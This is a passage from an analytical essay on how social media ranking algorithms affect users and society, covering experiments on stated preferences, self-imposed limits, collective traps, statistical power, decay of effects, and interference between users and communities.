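When asked which values the algorithm promoted, participants from both parties gave answers that correlated slightly with their own values (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats). Their answers reflected the worse match that Democrats experienced, but both groups underestimated the mismatch, which makes them less likely to correct it.

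### Would feeds based on stated values be better?

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed that does this, using the same 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and users set a weight for each value with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, much as X does with predicted reactions. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets (4 × 1) + (2 × −0.5) = 3 points.

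In one experiment, 47 people could adjust all 19 sliders, and the researchers used the settings to reorder 188 samples of posts from the participants' X feeds. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. On average, the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order and 47% in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of 0.06).

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see, but a low tau isn't enough to support that conclusion. Ranking the posts randomly or by length would also give a tau of about zero. The value-based ranking ignores whether a post is funny, recent or written by a friend, all of which the user may care about. A low tau shows that engagement and stated values are different criteria, but not that users would be happier with a feed ranked by their stated values.

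The experiments tested only whether people could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their chosen values. People picked the right feed about 73% of the time when one value had been adjusted and about 62% when more than one had, compared with 50% for guessing. If people often can't recognize a feed built to their own specification, they would find it hard to notice when a feed had moved away from that specification. The test was fairly hard, though, because X's algorithm had already selected all the posts in both feeds.

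Giving people what they say they want may also have drawbacks for others. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and users saw fewer posts of any kind from the other side.

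The extra one-sidedness may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. Many tweets also had tied scores, because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without the extra one-sidedness. Still, the result shows that a feed can match each user's stated preferences and yet be worse for the public.

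Companies already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about posts and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so ranking still depends mostly on engagement.

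### Limits that people set for themselves

People who say they want to use social media less may just be saying what sounds respectable. A stronger test is whether they will restrict their own future use when given the chance. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such a test with about 2,000 American smartphone users, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

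In one part of the experiment, the researchers measured habit by paying some participants to use the apps less for three weeks, at $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes below for the three weeks after that. If people decided afresh each day how much to use these apps, the effect should have ended when the payments stopped. Its persistence suggests that using the apps one day makes people more likely to use them the next.

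The other part measured self-control. Some participants got an app that let them set daily limits on their own use, starting the next day. They were not paid to set limits, and someone content with their own use would have had no reason to set one. Yet over 12 weeks this group used the apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the control group. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used both results to estimate an economic model, in which self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

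The limits people set are probably the best evidence that individual users' behavior differs from what they would choose on reflection, because these people backed their stated preference by constraining themselves. The 31% is less certain because it depends on the model, particularly the assumption that the plan a person makes in advance is their real preference and the later urge to keep scrolling is a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for most people who set a limit, but someone can also plan a week of little scrolling and then change their mind for good reasons.

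The experiment covers whole apps, including messages from friends, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The Facebook experiments showed that ranking increases use, but the two results together don't show that the time ranking adds is the time people regret. People may be glad when a better-chosen feed keeps them reading for another ten minutes.

The results on correctability are mixed. A simple tool for limiting use helped people follow their own plans, and the habit weakened when they cut back. But the limits reduced use by only about half the amount that self-control problems account for in the model. Participants were also partly unaware of these problems, which would make them less likely to look for such a tool.

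### Users who would prefer a platform not to exist

Time limits don't help with a problem that users cause for each other. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could have real consequences.

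The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. By the usual economic measure, the platforms are therefore worth a lot to their users. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of most students at the same university, including the user's own. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

The two answers are consistent, because being the only person without an account is worse than nobody having one. The table treats the averages for TikTok as one student's valuations and sets the value of a campus without TikTok at zero.

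| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 |

The student can't reach the first row alone. If they quit while everyone else stays, they go from −$28 to −$87, so they stay. If all the other students have similar valuations, they stay too, and each is $28 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's are worse off in this sense.

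The words "alone or together" in the definition of correctability are meant to cover cases like this. Nobody has deceived the students or weakened their self-control, and a company could cite their continued use as a revealed preference for the product. But the students can correct the situation only by acting together.

The study has several limits. The students priced four weeks without the platform, and a world where it had never existed might be quite different, for better or worse. College students may also fear missing out more than other users do. The trap comes from the social network, not the ranking, so a chronological platform could produce it too. Finally, the study measured correctability at one time, while the working test is whether correctability is falling. A trap that gets no harder to leave over time is bad, but it is not a progressive loss of control.

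Governments can act for people who can't coordinate by themselves, and a bipartisan majority of Americans supported more government rules for social media companies in an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*). Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) thinks other countries may treat this as a trial. A new default would change what most people see, but it wouldn't help a student who wants everyone to leave TikTok, because everyone would still be using it.

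### Do people choose ranked feeds knowingly?

A simpler reading is that many people know what a ranked feed is and like it. They may complain about the time they spend on it, as people complain about television, without wanting anything else. Survey evidence gives this view some support. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but that among the heaviest social media users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

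The people who see the most of ranked feeds are the most likely to say they want them. The evidence against the algorithm in the studies of X also comes from stated preferences, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss them here. This preference for ranked feeds also fits Milli and colleagues' finding that people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, though they disliked the political tweets it chose. Someone can reasonably want a ranked feed with less political abuse.

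But the survey doesn't show whether the heavy use or the preference came first. People who enjoy ranked feeds will naturally use social media more. Heavy use may also create the preference, either because the system has learned more about these users and serves them better, or because their tastes have adapted to what it shows. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on YouGov's data from late August, suggests that tastes adapt and the most regular users learn to appreciate the algorithm. It also reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, which could also explain the link. If young people both use social media more and like ranked feeds more, heavy use need not have changed anyone's preference.

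Using a ranked feed does not show that someone has chosen it. Most participants in the X experiment were using the algorithmic feed when they joined, but it was the default. Well over a third of even the heaviest users in YouGov's survey would prefer a chronological feed, and many of them probably scroll through a ranked one every day because the app opens on it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations for the heavy users' preference. Researchers would randomly assign new users to a ranked or a chronological feed for a year, then let everyone try both and ask which they preferred. If those who started on the ranked feed liked it more than the others did, exposure would have created part of their preference, though they might still endorse that preference.

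## How small an effect can an experiment see, and can small effects add up?

A year-long experiment on new users could show whether using ranked feeds makes people like them more, but it would need many participants to detect a small effect. Most of the effects on attitudes that researchers have found so far are well below 0.1 SD. How much such effects matter depends on whether they fade or add up. A shift of 0.03 SD might disappear within months, or it might be the first of twenty yearly shifts in the same direction.

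### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose researchers split people at random into two groups of n and compare the groups' average attitudes at the end. Even if the feed does nothing, the averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, which is √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, a result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect.

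Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate lands beyond the threshold about half the time, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of people in each group:

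n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would find 80% of the time. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also ask the same questions before the experiment starts. Most of the variation in people's final answers already existed then, and researchers can use the first answers to subtract much of it. If the first and last answers correlate at r, the number of people needed falls to 1 − r² times what it was.

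| Effect to detect | People per group, no baseline | Baseline correlation 0.8 | Baseline correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 570 | 300 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,000 | 6,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 57,000 | 30,000 |

The X experiment shows how much a baseline measurement can improve precision. Gauthier and colleagues asked how people felt about the parties before and after the experiment, but asked about policy and the news only afterwards. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the standard error was about 0.02 SD for feelings about the parties and 0.043 SD for policy and news. They would have needed roughly five times as many people to make the policy and news estimate as precise through recruitment alone.

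Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants for their test of redesigned feeds. They write that they "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks". At the same cost per participant, recruiting two groups of 157,000 people each would cost more than $13 million.

Platforms don't have this problem with behaviour they record automatically. With 10 million users in each group, a company could detect a change of about 0.0013 SD in time spent or videos watched, but it would still have to ask users about their attitudes.

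### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

The switch-on comparison in the X experiment included 1,206 people and had a standard error of 0.043 SD. Its minimum detectable effect was 0.12 SD, and its estimate was the same size. An estimate this close to the minimum a study can detect is more likely to be too high than too low.

This is because, with this standard error, an estimate has to be at least 0.084 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, any significant positive estimate must be too large. The table shows what would happen if researchers repeated the experiment many times.

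| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 11% | 0.10 SD | 3.5 times |
| 0.06 SD | 29% | 0.11 SD | 1.9 times |
| 0.12 SD | 80% | 0.14 SD | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating this exaggeration ratio for published results. The ratio is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. In one of their examples, a study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl first. Most known influences on a baby's sex change the probability by about 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, statistically significant results from a study of that size would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would be in the wrong direction.

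The calculation depends heavily on a guess at the true effect, which must come from outside the study. Lakens (2025) notes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that Gelman has also said the method's value is mainly rhetorical and that he would not use it in practice. This seems right as a limit on the method, which can show that an estimate may be inflated but not by how much.

The warning is moderate for the X experiment. The estimate is well above the threshold of 0.084 SD, and if the true effect were only 0.03 SD, an estimate of 0.12 SD or more would appear less than 2% of the time. Someone who was previously 95% confident that the effect was within 0.1 SD of zero should now estimate it at about 0.07 SD, which is still above zero but only a little over half the published figure.

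The effects in the experiments that moved hostile posts up or down were closer to the limit of what could be detected. The intervals that Piccardi and colleagues report imply minimum detectable effects of about 2.8 points of warmth for removing hostility and 3.3 points for adding it, and the estimates were smaller, at 2.1 and 2.5 points. If the true effect of each change were 1 point, the significant estimates would average about 2.5 points or more. But the two experiments would then both reach significance only about 2% of the time, so the true effects are probably larger than 1 point but smaller than the published estimates. The average effect of the redesigned feeds, 0.027 SD, is also below that study's minimum detectable effect of about 0.034 SD.

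### Small effects over many years

Let x(t) be the difference in attitudes, in SD, between people who have used a ranked feed for t years and otherwise similar people who haven't. Each year, people keep a fraction ρ of the effect they already had, and the feed adds a new push of δ:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + δ

If ρ is 1, nothing fades and the effect grows by δ every year without limit. If ρ is less than 1, the effect levels off at δ/(1 − ρ), where the amount that fades each year equals the amount the feed adds. The table uses a yearly push (δ) of 0.03 SD.

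| Years | Nothing fades (ρ = 1) | A tenth fades each year (ρ = 0.9) | Half fades each year (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 3 | 0.09 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 10 | 0.30 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 20 | 0.60 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.06 SD |

An effect of 0.6 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 73rd, while 0.06 SD would move them to the 52nd. Yet a one-year experiment would give the same result in both cases.

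Running the experiment for three years would not help much. By then the effect is 0.09 SD if nothing fades and 0.0525 SD if half fades each year, a difference of 0.0375 SD. By the rule above, detecting that difference would take about 11,000 people per group if researchers already knew that the yearly push was 0.03 SD. If they didn't, they would have to test whether the effect after three years is three times the effect after one, which triples any error in the first-year estimate. Even if people's answers after one year and after three had a correlation of 0.8, this would take about 58,000 people per group, all of whom would have to stay on their assigned feeds for three years.

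For affective polarization, the past trend makes the effects in the most alarming column unlikely. A push of 0.03 SD a year that never faded would by itself have raised polarization among users of ranked feeds faster than the US average of 0.021 SD a year, so something else would have had to offset part of it. A smaller push, or one that fades, fits the trend better. This comparison provides little evidence about other outcomes, such as opinions on Ukraine or trust in news organizations.

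The model also assumes that the yearly push stays the same. It could shrink as people learn to discount what they see. It could also grow if people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, as they have on X, because those accounts may sustain an opinion that would otherwise fade.

Recommender engineers use an equation of the same form. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models users' satisfaction with a Google-style recommender. Each nourishing recommendation ("kale") adds 1 to a running total, each tempting but poor one ("chocolate") subtracts 1, and older recommendations count for less. Any one recommendation changes the total so little that a learning system struggles to detect slow changes in users. Outside researchers struggle to detect them for much the same reason.

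### How long do the effects last?

One-off attempts to change political feelings usually fade fast. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) reviewed 77 treatments meant to reduce polarization and found an average improvement of 5.4 points, which decayed within two weeks. In an experiment described in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, people from opposing parties talked about their idea of a perfect day. The conversations had a larger effect, reversing about two decades' worth of growth in affective polarization, but it decayed within three months.

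Feeds differ from these treatments because the exposure continues. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effect of one exposure to partisan media fades quickly and that the effects of many exposures accumulate. In the model, these can both be true, because repeated exposure builds up an effect until fading cancels out what each new exposure adds. The faster effects fade, the lower this limit is and the sooner people reach it. An experiment that runs for much longer than effects take to fade will therefore measure nearly the whole long-run effect.

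Stray and colleagues make this argument about their redesigned feeds. They say that users adjust to a new algorithm over about three months, and their participants had used the feeds for three to four months by the last survey. If they are right about the adjustment period, the effect would not grow much beyond 0.03 SD with the same exposure.

They cite a paper by Mladenov and colleagues for the three months. It gives two examples of slow change, neither of which involves attitudes. In one, Google varied the number and quality of ads, and users' tendency to click on them changed "over a period of months". In the other, YouTube recommended more varied videos, and engagement changed slowly and persistently.

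Three months is a reasonable estimate of how long a ranking change takes to have most of its effect on how much people use a platform. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, about half of the long-run effect on daily use appears after one month. If half of the remaining effect appears each month after that, seven-eighths of it is there after three months. In the experiment that paid Americans to use their apps less, the reduction that outlasted the payments halved roughly every month, which suggests a similar speed.

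Other effects take longer to settle. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In the model, that means a half-life of more than two months. Effects can also shrink while the treatment continues. Pinterest found that a badge feature raised daily use by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%. Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long-running ones are not a representative sample.

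The null results from Facebook narrow the possibilities for attitudes. Suppose years of ranking had raised users' affective polarization by 0.6 SD, and that switching to a chronological feed ended the ranking's influence. The drop after three months would depend on how fast the effect fades:

- With a half-life of one month, polarization would fall by about 0.5 SD.
- With a half-life of one year, it would fall by about 0.1 SD.
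- If only a tenth fades each year, it would fall by less than 0.02 SD.

The Facebook experiments make a true effect above 0.06 SD unlikely, so they count strongly against the first two cases. They could not have detected the third. A large accumulated effect is therefore possible only if it fades slowly, over years. (The new follows on X suggest that switching off a ranking does not completely end its influence, which makes this argument somewhat weaker.)

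To measure directly how effects fade, researchers would have to restore people's usual feeds and survey them again months later. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people while the altered feeds were still running. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after their experiment ended, when the effects on emotions were no longer significant, and think those effects were probably short-lived. The effect on warmth toward the other party held up better. Removing hostile posts raised warmth by 3.2 points in surveys inside the feed and by 2.1 points the day after. The difference between those figures could easily be due to chance, and one day is too short to show much about fading.

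Changes in people's feelings toward the parties seem more likely to fade fairly fast, since even dramatic improvements have disappeared within months. There is less evidence that changes in opinions about particular issues fade this way, and even less for changes in habits such as whom people follow.

### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small, which a non-significant result alone does not show. They first choose a bound, the smallest effect they would consider important. They then test two hypotheses: that the true effect is at or above the bound, and that it is at or below the negative of the bound. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is smaller than the bound in either direction. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive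 bounds.

For example, an estimate of 0.01 SD with a standard error of 0.015 has a 90% interval from about −0.015 to 0.035. It passes the test with a bound of 0.05 SD and fails with a bound of 0.03. If the true effect is zero, each group needs about 17.1 divided by the square of the bound in people for an 80% chance of passing, or 19,000 people for a bound of 0.03 SD. This is slightly more than the number needed to detect an effect as large as the bound.

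The 0.12 SD that Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out is a bound of this kind. One of their eight intervals reached 0.111 SD, so a much lower bound would not have covered them all. Their result is reassuring, but Gauthier and colleagues' main finding, which they describe as substantial, is an effect of the same size from switching on X's algorithm.

A Bayes factor can also support a null result. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here that deactivating Facebook has an effect and that it has none. In the French deactivation experiment, Arceneaux and colleagues report Bayes factors between 0.06 and 0.14 for polarization, so the data were roughly 7 to 17 times as likely if there was no effect. But these figures depend on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts. Data can favour no effect over a large one without distinguishing no effect from an effect of 0.03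 SD.

Someone has to choose the bound by deciding how much change matters, which statistics can't determine. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.03 SD is 1.5 percentage points. Few people would notice a change of that size among their friends, but it could decide a close referendum. A company that wants to show its feed is harmless has a reason to prefer a wide bound, and its critics a narrow one, so the choice is more credible if researchers publish it before they see the data.

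The effect size that a short experiment must rule out also depends on how long effects last. Suppose a regulator decides that a feed may not shift opinion by more than 0.3 SD over 20 years. If half of any effect fades each year, a yearly shift of up to 0.15 SD is acceptable, and a one-year experiment with about 760 people per group could show that the shift is below that limit. If nothing fades, the limit is 0.015 SD a year and the experiment needs about 76,000 people per group. The regulator would have to choose between these designs before knowing how fast the effects fade.

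## What do experiments on individual users miss about a whole society?

Even an experiment with 76,000 people per group would change only those people's feeds. Their friends, the politicians they follow and the people who write the posts would carry on as before. A platform's real ranking applies to almost everyone at once. If people affect one another, changing everyone's feed could affect each person much more, or much less, than changing that person's feed alone.

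### One person's feed and everyone's

The problem is interference, which means that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. In a simple model, T is 1 for someone with a ranked feed and 0 for someone without one, and S is the share of the whole population with a ranked feed. A person's attitude, in SD from where it would be if nobody had a ranked feed, is

y = a × T + b × S

Here a is the effect of the person's own feed, and b is the effect of living in a society where everyone has a ranked feed. Suppose a is 0.03 and b is 0.3.

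| Share of the population with a ranked feed | Average attitude with the feed | Average attitude without it | Difference in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.03 SD | 0.00 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Half | 0.18 SD | 0.15 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Almost everyone | 0.33 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.03 SD |

The difference between the groups is always 0.03 SD, because both live in the same society and b cancels out when researchers subtract the averages. But moving from a society without ranked feeds to one where everyone has them changes the average attitude by 0.33 SD, eleven times as much. Recruiting more people doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of a. The Meta experiments roughly match the bottom row, since they changed the feeds of thousands of people while nearly everyone else kept the usual ranking.

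The 0.3 is invented. If b is zero, the small experiment correctly measures the effect on the whole society. If b is −0.03, the experiment measures an effect that would vanish once everyone had the feed. The null results from Facebook make it unlikely that a is above 0.06 SD, but they are compatible with any of these values of b.

Researchers have measured both the direct and indirect effects in at least one case. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide Facebook experiment that let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and its effects on users' friends added another 280,000, making the total more than five times the direct effect.

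Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments on individuals probably understate the effects of social media for this reason, but they accept that feedback between people can also dampen or even reverse an effect. The voting experiment is a favourable case for their argument because its message concerned an act that people could announce to all their friends with one click. A slightly cooler feeling toward the other party is much less visible.

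### How one feed affects another

Recommenders can affect users in a control group, most obviously through their friends. A user on a chronological feed still reads posts by people whose feeds are ranked, and talks to them offline. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and concluded that a control group on a social platform can never be fully isolated from what the treatment group does.

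Treated users can also affect the control group through the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a one-week experiment with celebrity videos on a platform whose recommender learns from all users' pooled behaviour. When treated users watch different videos, the control group's recommendations change too. The control group is then partly treated, which makes the measured effect too small. The bias was probably slight in this case, because the intervention altered only about 0.25% of what treated users saw each day.

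Competition between creators can make an algorithm's estimated effect too large. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) examines experiments in which a platform tries a new algorithm on the posts of randomly chosen creators. If the algorithm scores those posts higher, they crowd out other creators' posts.

Suppose 200 creators share 10,000 views, or 50 each, and a new algorithm raises the scores of half of them. The treated creators now get 60 views each and the others get 40. Comparing the two groups suggests that the algorithm gains a creator 20 views. But if the platform applies it to all 200, they still share 10,000 views and get 50 each. In the model, a is 20 and b is −20.

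Attention is limited in politics too, so some effects on users may work this way. If a ranking helps one party's posts reach a few thousand people, that party may gain support among them. But if both parties learn to exploit the same ranking, their gains could cancel out.

### What ranking teaches the people who post

In the channels described so far, the supply of posts is taken as given. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this leaves out half the problem. When a ranking system rewards some messages, the people who post learn what spreads and make more of it, which over time changes what there is to read. Clementson describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment", much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes culture as variants competing to spread.

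This channel could make b large even if a is tiny. A politician with a million followers won't notice if an experiment moves a thousand of them to a chronological feed, and will keep writing for the other 999,000. If a platform changes everyone's feed, a different kind of post immediately gets the most attention, and the politician adapts. The new posts also reach people on chronological feeds and people who only see them quoted on television. Short experiments could therefore find almost no persuasion while the ranking was changing public debate.

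Clementson's article is a commentary, so it shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that the supply has changed much. The best test so far is a change Facebook made in January 2018. The change, called "Meaningful Social Interactions", gave more weight to posts likely to draw comments and reactions, and less to posts from Pages, which include news outlets.

The social media managers of one Polish party later told a visiting Facebook team that they had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, according to an internal company report cited in a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2021). Mainstream parties in several European countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics", and news organizations made similar complaints.

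These are first-hand accounts from people who write the posts, but politicians also have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks. An analysis for the newspaper by Dominik Batorski, who founded a Polish analytics firm, supports only part of their account. Negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018, which fits the claim about incentives. But the opposition party Civic Platform seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

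*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that posts by local Republican parties in the United States got twice as many shares as posts by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, though the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the rise in Republican shares did not appear on Twitter, so a general surge of Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. But the rise began in the fall of 2018, several months after Facebook announced its algorithm change, and Reuning and colleagues say only that the algorithm may have caused it. Shares also measure how posts spread, not whether parties changed what they wrote.

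The political content of feeds also changed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares the political share of users' feeds with an estimate of what it would have been without each of three ranking changes. The 2018 change had the largest effect, which was immediate and lasting. The paper suggests that political posts survived the demotion of Pages because they provoke the kind of discussion the new formula rewarded.

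The same study shows the weakness of before-and-after comparisons. An earlier ranking change, in June 2016, had no significant effect on the political share for two years. The share then rose, by up to 9.1% after four years, but by then Facebook had made the 2018 change, which may have caused much of that rise.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses Italian and American surveys from before and after the 2018 change to look for effects on attitudes. Ideological extremism and affective polarization increased more among people who used Facebook, or in Italy people who formed their opinions through the internet, than among people who didn't. The ranking may have caused this, but Italy also held a general election in 2018 and the US held midterms, which may have affected people who follow politics online differently from others.

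Comparing users with non-users also can't measure b. If parties post more attacks and television repeats them, non-users hear them too, and any effect common to both groups cancels out when the groups are compared. Even when a whole platform changes, this design estimates only the extra effect on the people who use it.

It is also uncertain how much of the change in supply comes from ranking. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that audiences' feedback to the people who make content is by far the largest effect of social media, and thinks platforms like people to believe their algorithms are powerful. A politician on a purely chronological platform would still see which posts got the most likes and could learn to write more like them. Ranking probably strengthens this effect by giving popular posts more readers, but a chronological feed wouldn't remove it.

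If posters adapt to a ranking, correcting it may not bring back the kind of posts they made before. Facebook once gave an angry reaction a score of five, then reduced it in stages to zero by October 2020. A year later, the social media manager of Confederation, a far-right Polish party that did well with emotional posts, told the Post that the party had noticed little difference. This is one party's impression, but a party that has built an audience on anger has reason to keep posting angry content.

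### Experiments on whole rankings

Researchers can measure such effects by assigning people to different rankings that evolve separately. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues did this with hundreds of participants on a small website (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2026). Each participant saw a ranked list of news articles, picked one to read and could then "highlight" it, which is like sharing or liking. Those choices changed the order of the list for later participants.

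The experiment compared two ranking rules. Under the neutral rule, everyone saw the same ranking and an article gained one point for each click. Under the engagement rule, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and a highlighted click was worth 101 points.

For example, suppose 100 left-leaning readers visit the site. Eighty are moderate and click a moderate article, but only 5% of them highlight it. The other 20 hold extreme views and click an extreme article, and 30% of them highlight it.

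| Article | Clicks | Highlights | Points, neutral rule | Points, engagement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80 | 4 | 80 | 480 |
| Extreme | 20 | 6 | 20 | 620 |

Under the engagement rule, the extreme article comes first even though only a quarter as many people clicked it. The next moderate reader is then more likely to click it, because people tend to click whatever is near the top of the list. D'Ignazi and colleagues found with real participants that the engagement rule made the articles people chose more extreme and moved left- and right-leaning readers' choices further apart.

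An experiment that gave a few people a different ranking of the same articles would miss this loop, because other readers' highlights would still determine which articles were popular. The result is therefore good evidence that interference can be positive, at least for what people read.

The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues is weaker evidence about real platforms. It did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. It also combined personalization with the reward for highlighting, so only their simulations separate the effects of the two. The reward was very large compared with X's, which weights a reply about ten times as heavily as a like. And because everyone on a list shares its history, the sample size that matters most is the number of lists, which is much smaller than the number of people.

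### Campuses, regions and countries

Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare whole communities that gained or lost a platform at different times. Facebook started at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job.

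Since most of a campus joined at about the same time, this estimate includes the effects of both a student's own use and everyone else's. It is close to the 0.09 SD improvement in well-being found when Americans left Facebook individually in 2018. If b were many times larger than a for well-being, the campus effect should have been much larger. But Facebook had changed a lot by 2018, and the two studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

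The study is less informative about ranking because Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so students were mostly looking at one another's profiles. More selective colleges also tended to get Facebook earlier. The method removes fixed differences between colleges, but if mental health was already worsening faster at selective ones, the estimate would be too high. The comparison also can't detect changes that reached every campus, since students at colleges without Facebook watched the same national politicians and news.

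The spread of fast mobile internet allows a similar comparison between regions. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries. Approval of government fell as coverage arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

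This is evidence of influence across whole regions, but social media feeds may account for only part of it, since mobile internet also brings news sites, messaging and video. It also isn't clear that the influence counts as divergence. The drop in approval partly reflected real corruption that people could now read about, and many of them would presumably endorse having learned of it.

Melnikov's *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (2021) applied the method to the United States, using surveys of about 1.8 million people. After 3G arrived, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative, but the gap between them mostly did not widen among people who used social media. This is some evidence against the view that feeds polarize their own users, but the internet may still have changed politics for people who rarely used it.

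Outages remove a platform from everyone in an area at once, and nobody chooses their timing. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. In weeks when anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. This link weakened or disappeared during internet or Facebook outages. The result suggests that feeds can help trigger violence by a few people, which a survey of average attitudes would probably miss. But outages are short, so they can reveal only fast effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who gave up cigarettes for a two-week trial would become irritable and gain weight, which would make smoking look healthy.

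Bans last longer, but governments usually impose them during a crisis. Ukraine blocked the Russian network VKontakte in 2017, during a war with Russian-backed forces. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) found that activity on the network fell sharply, even among pro-Russian users. Activity on a blocked site is easy to measure, but any change in Ukrainians' opinions of Russia that year could have come from the war.

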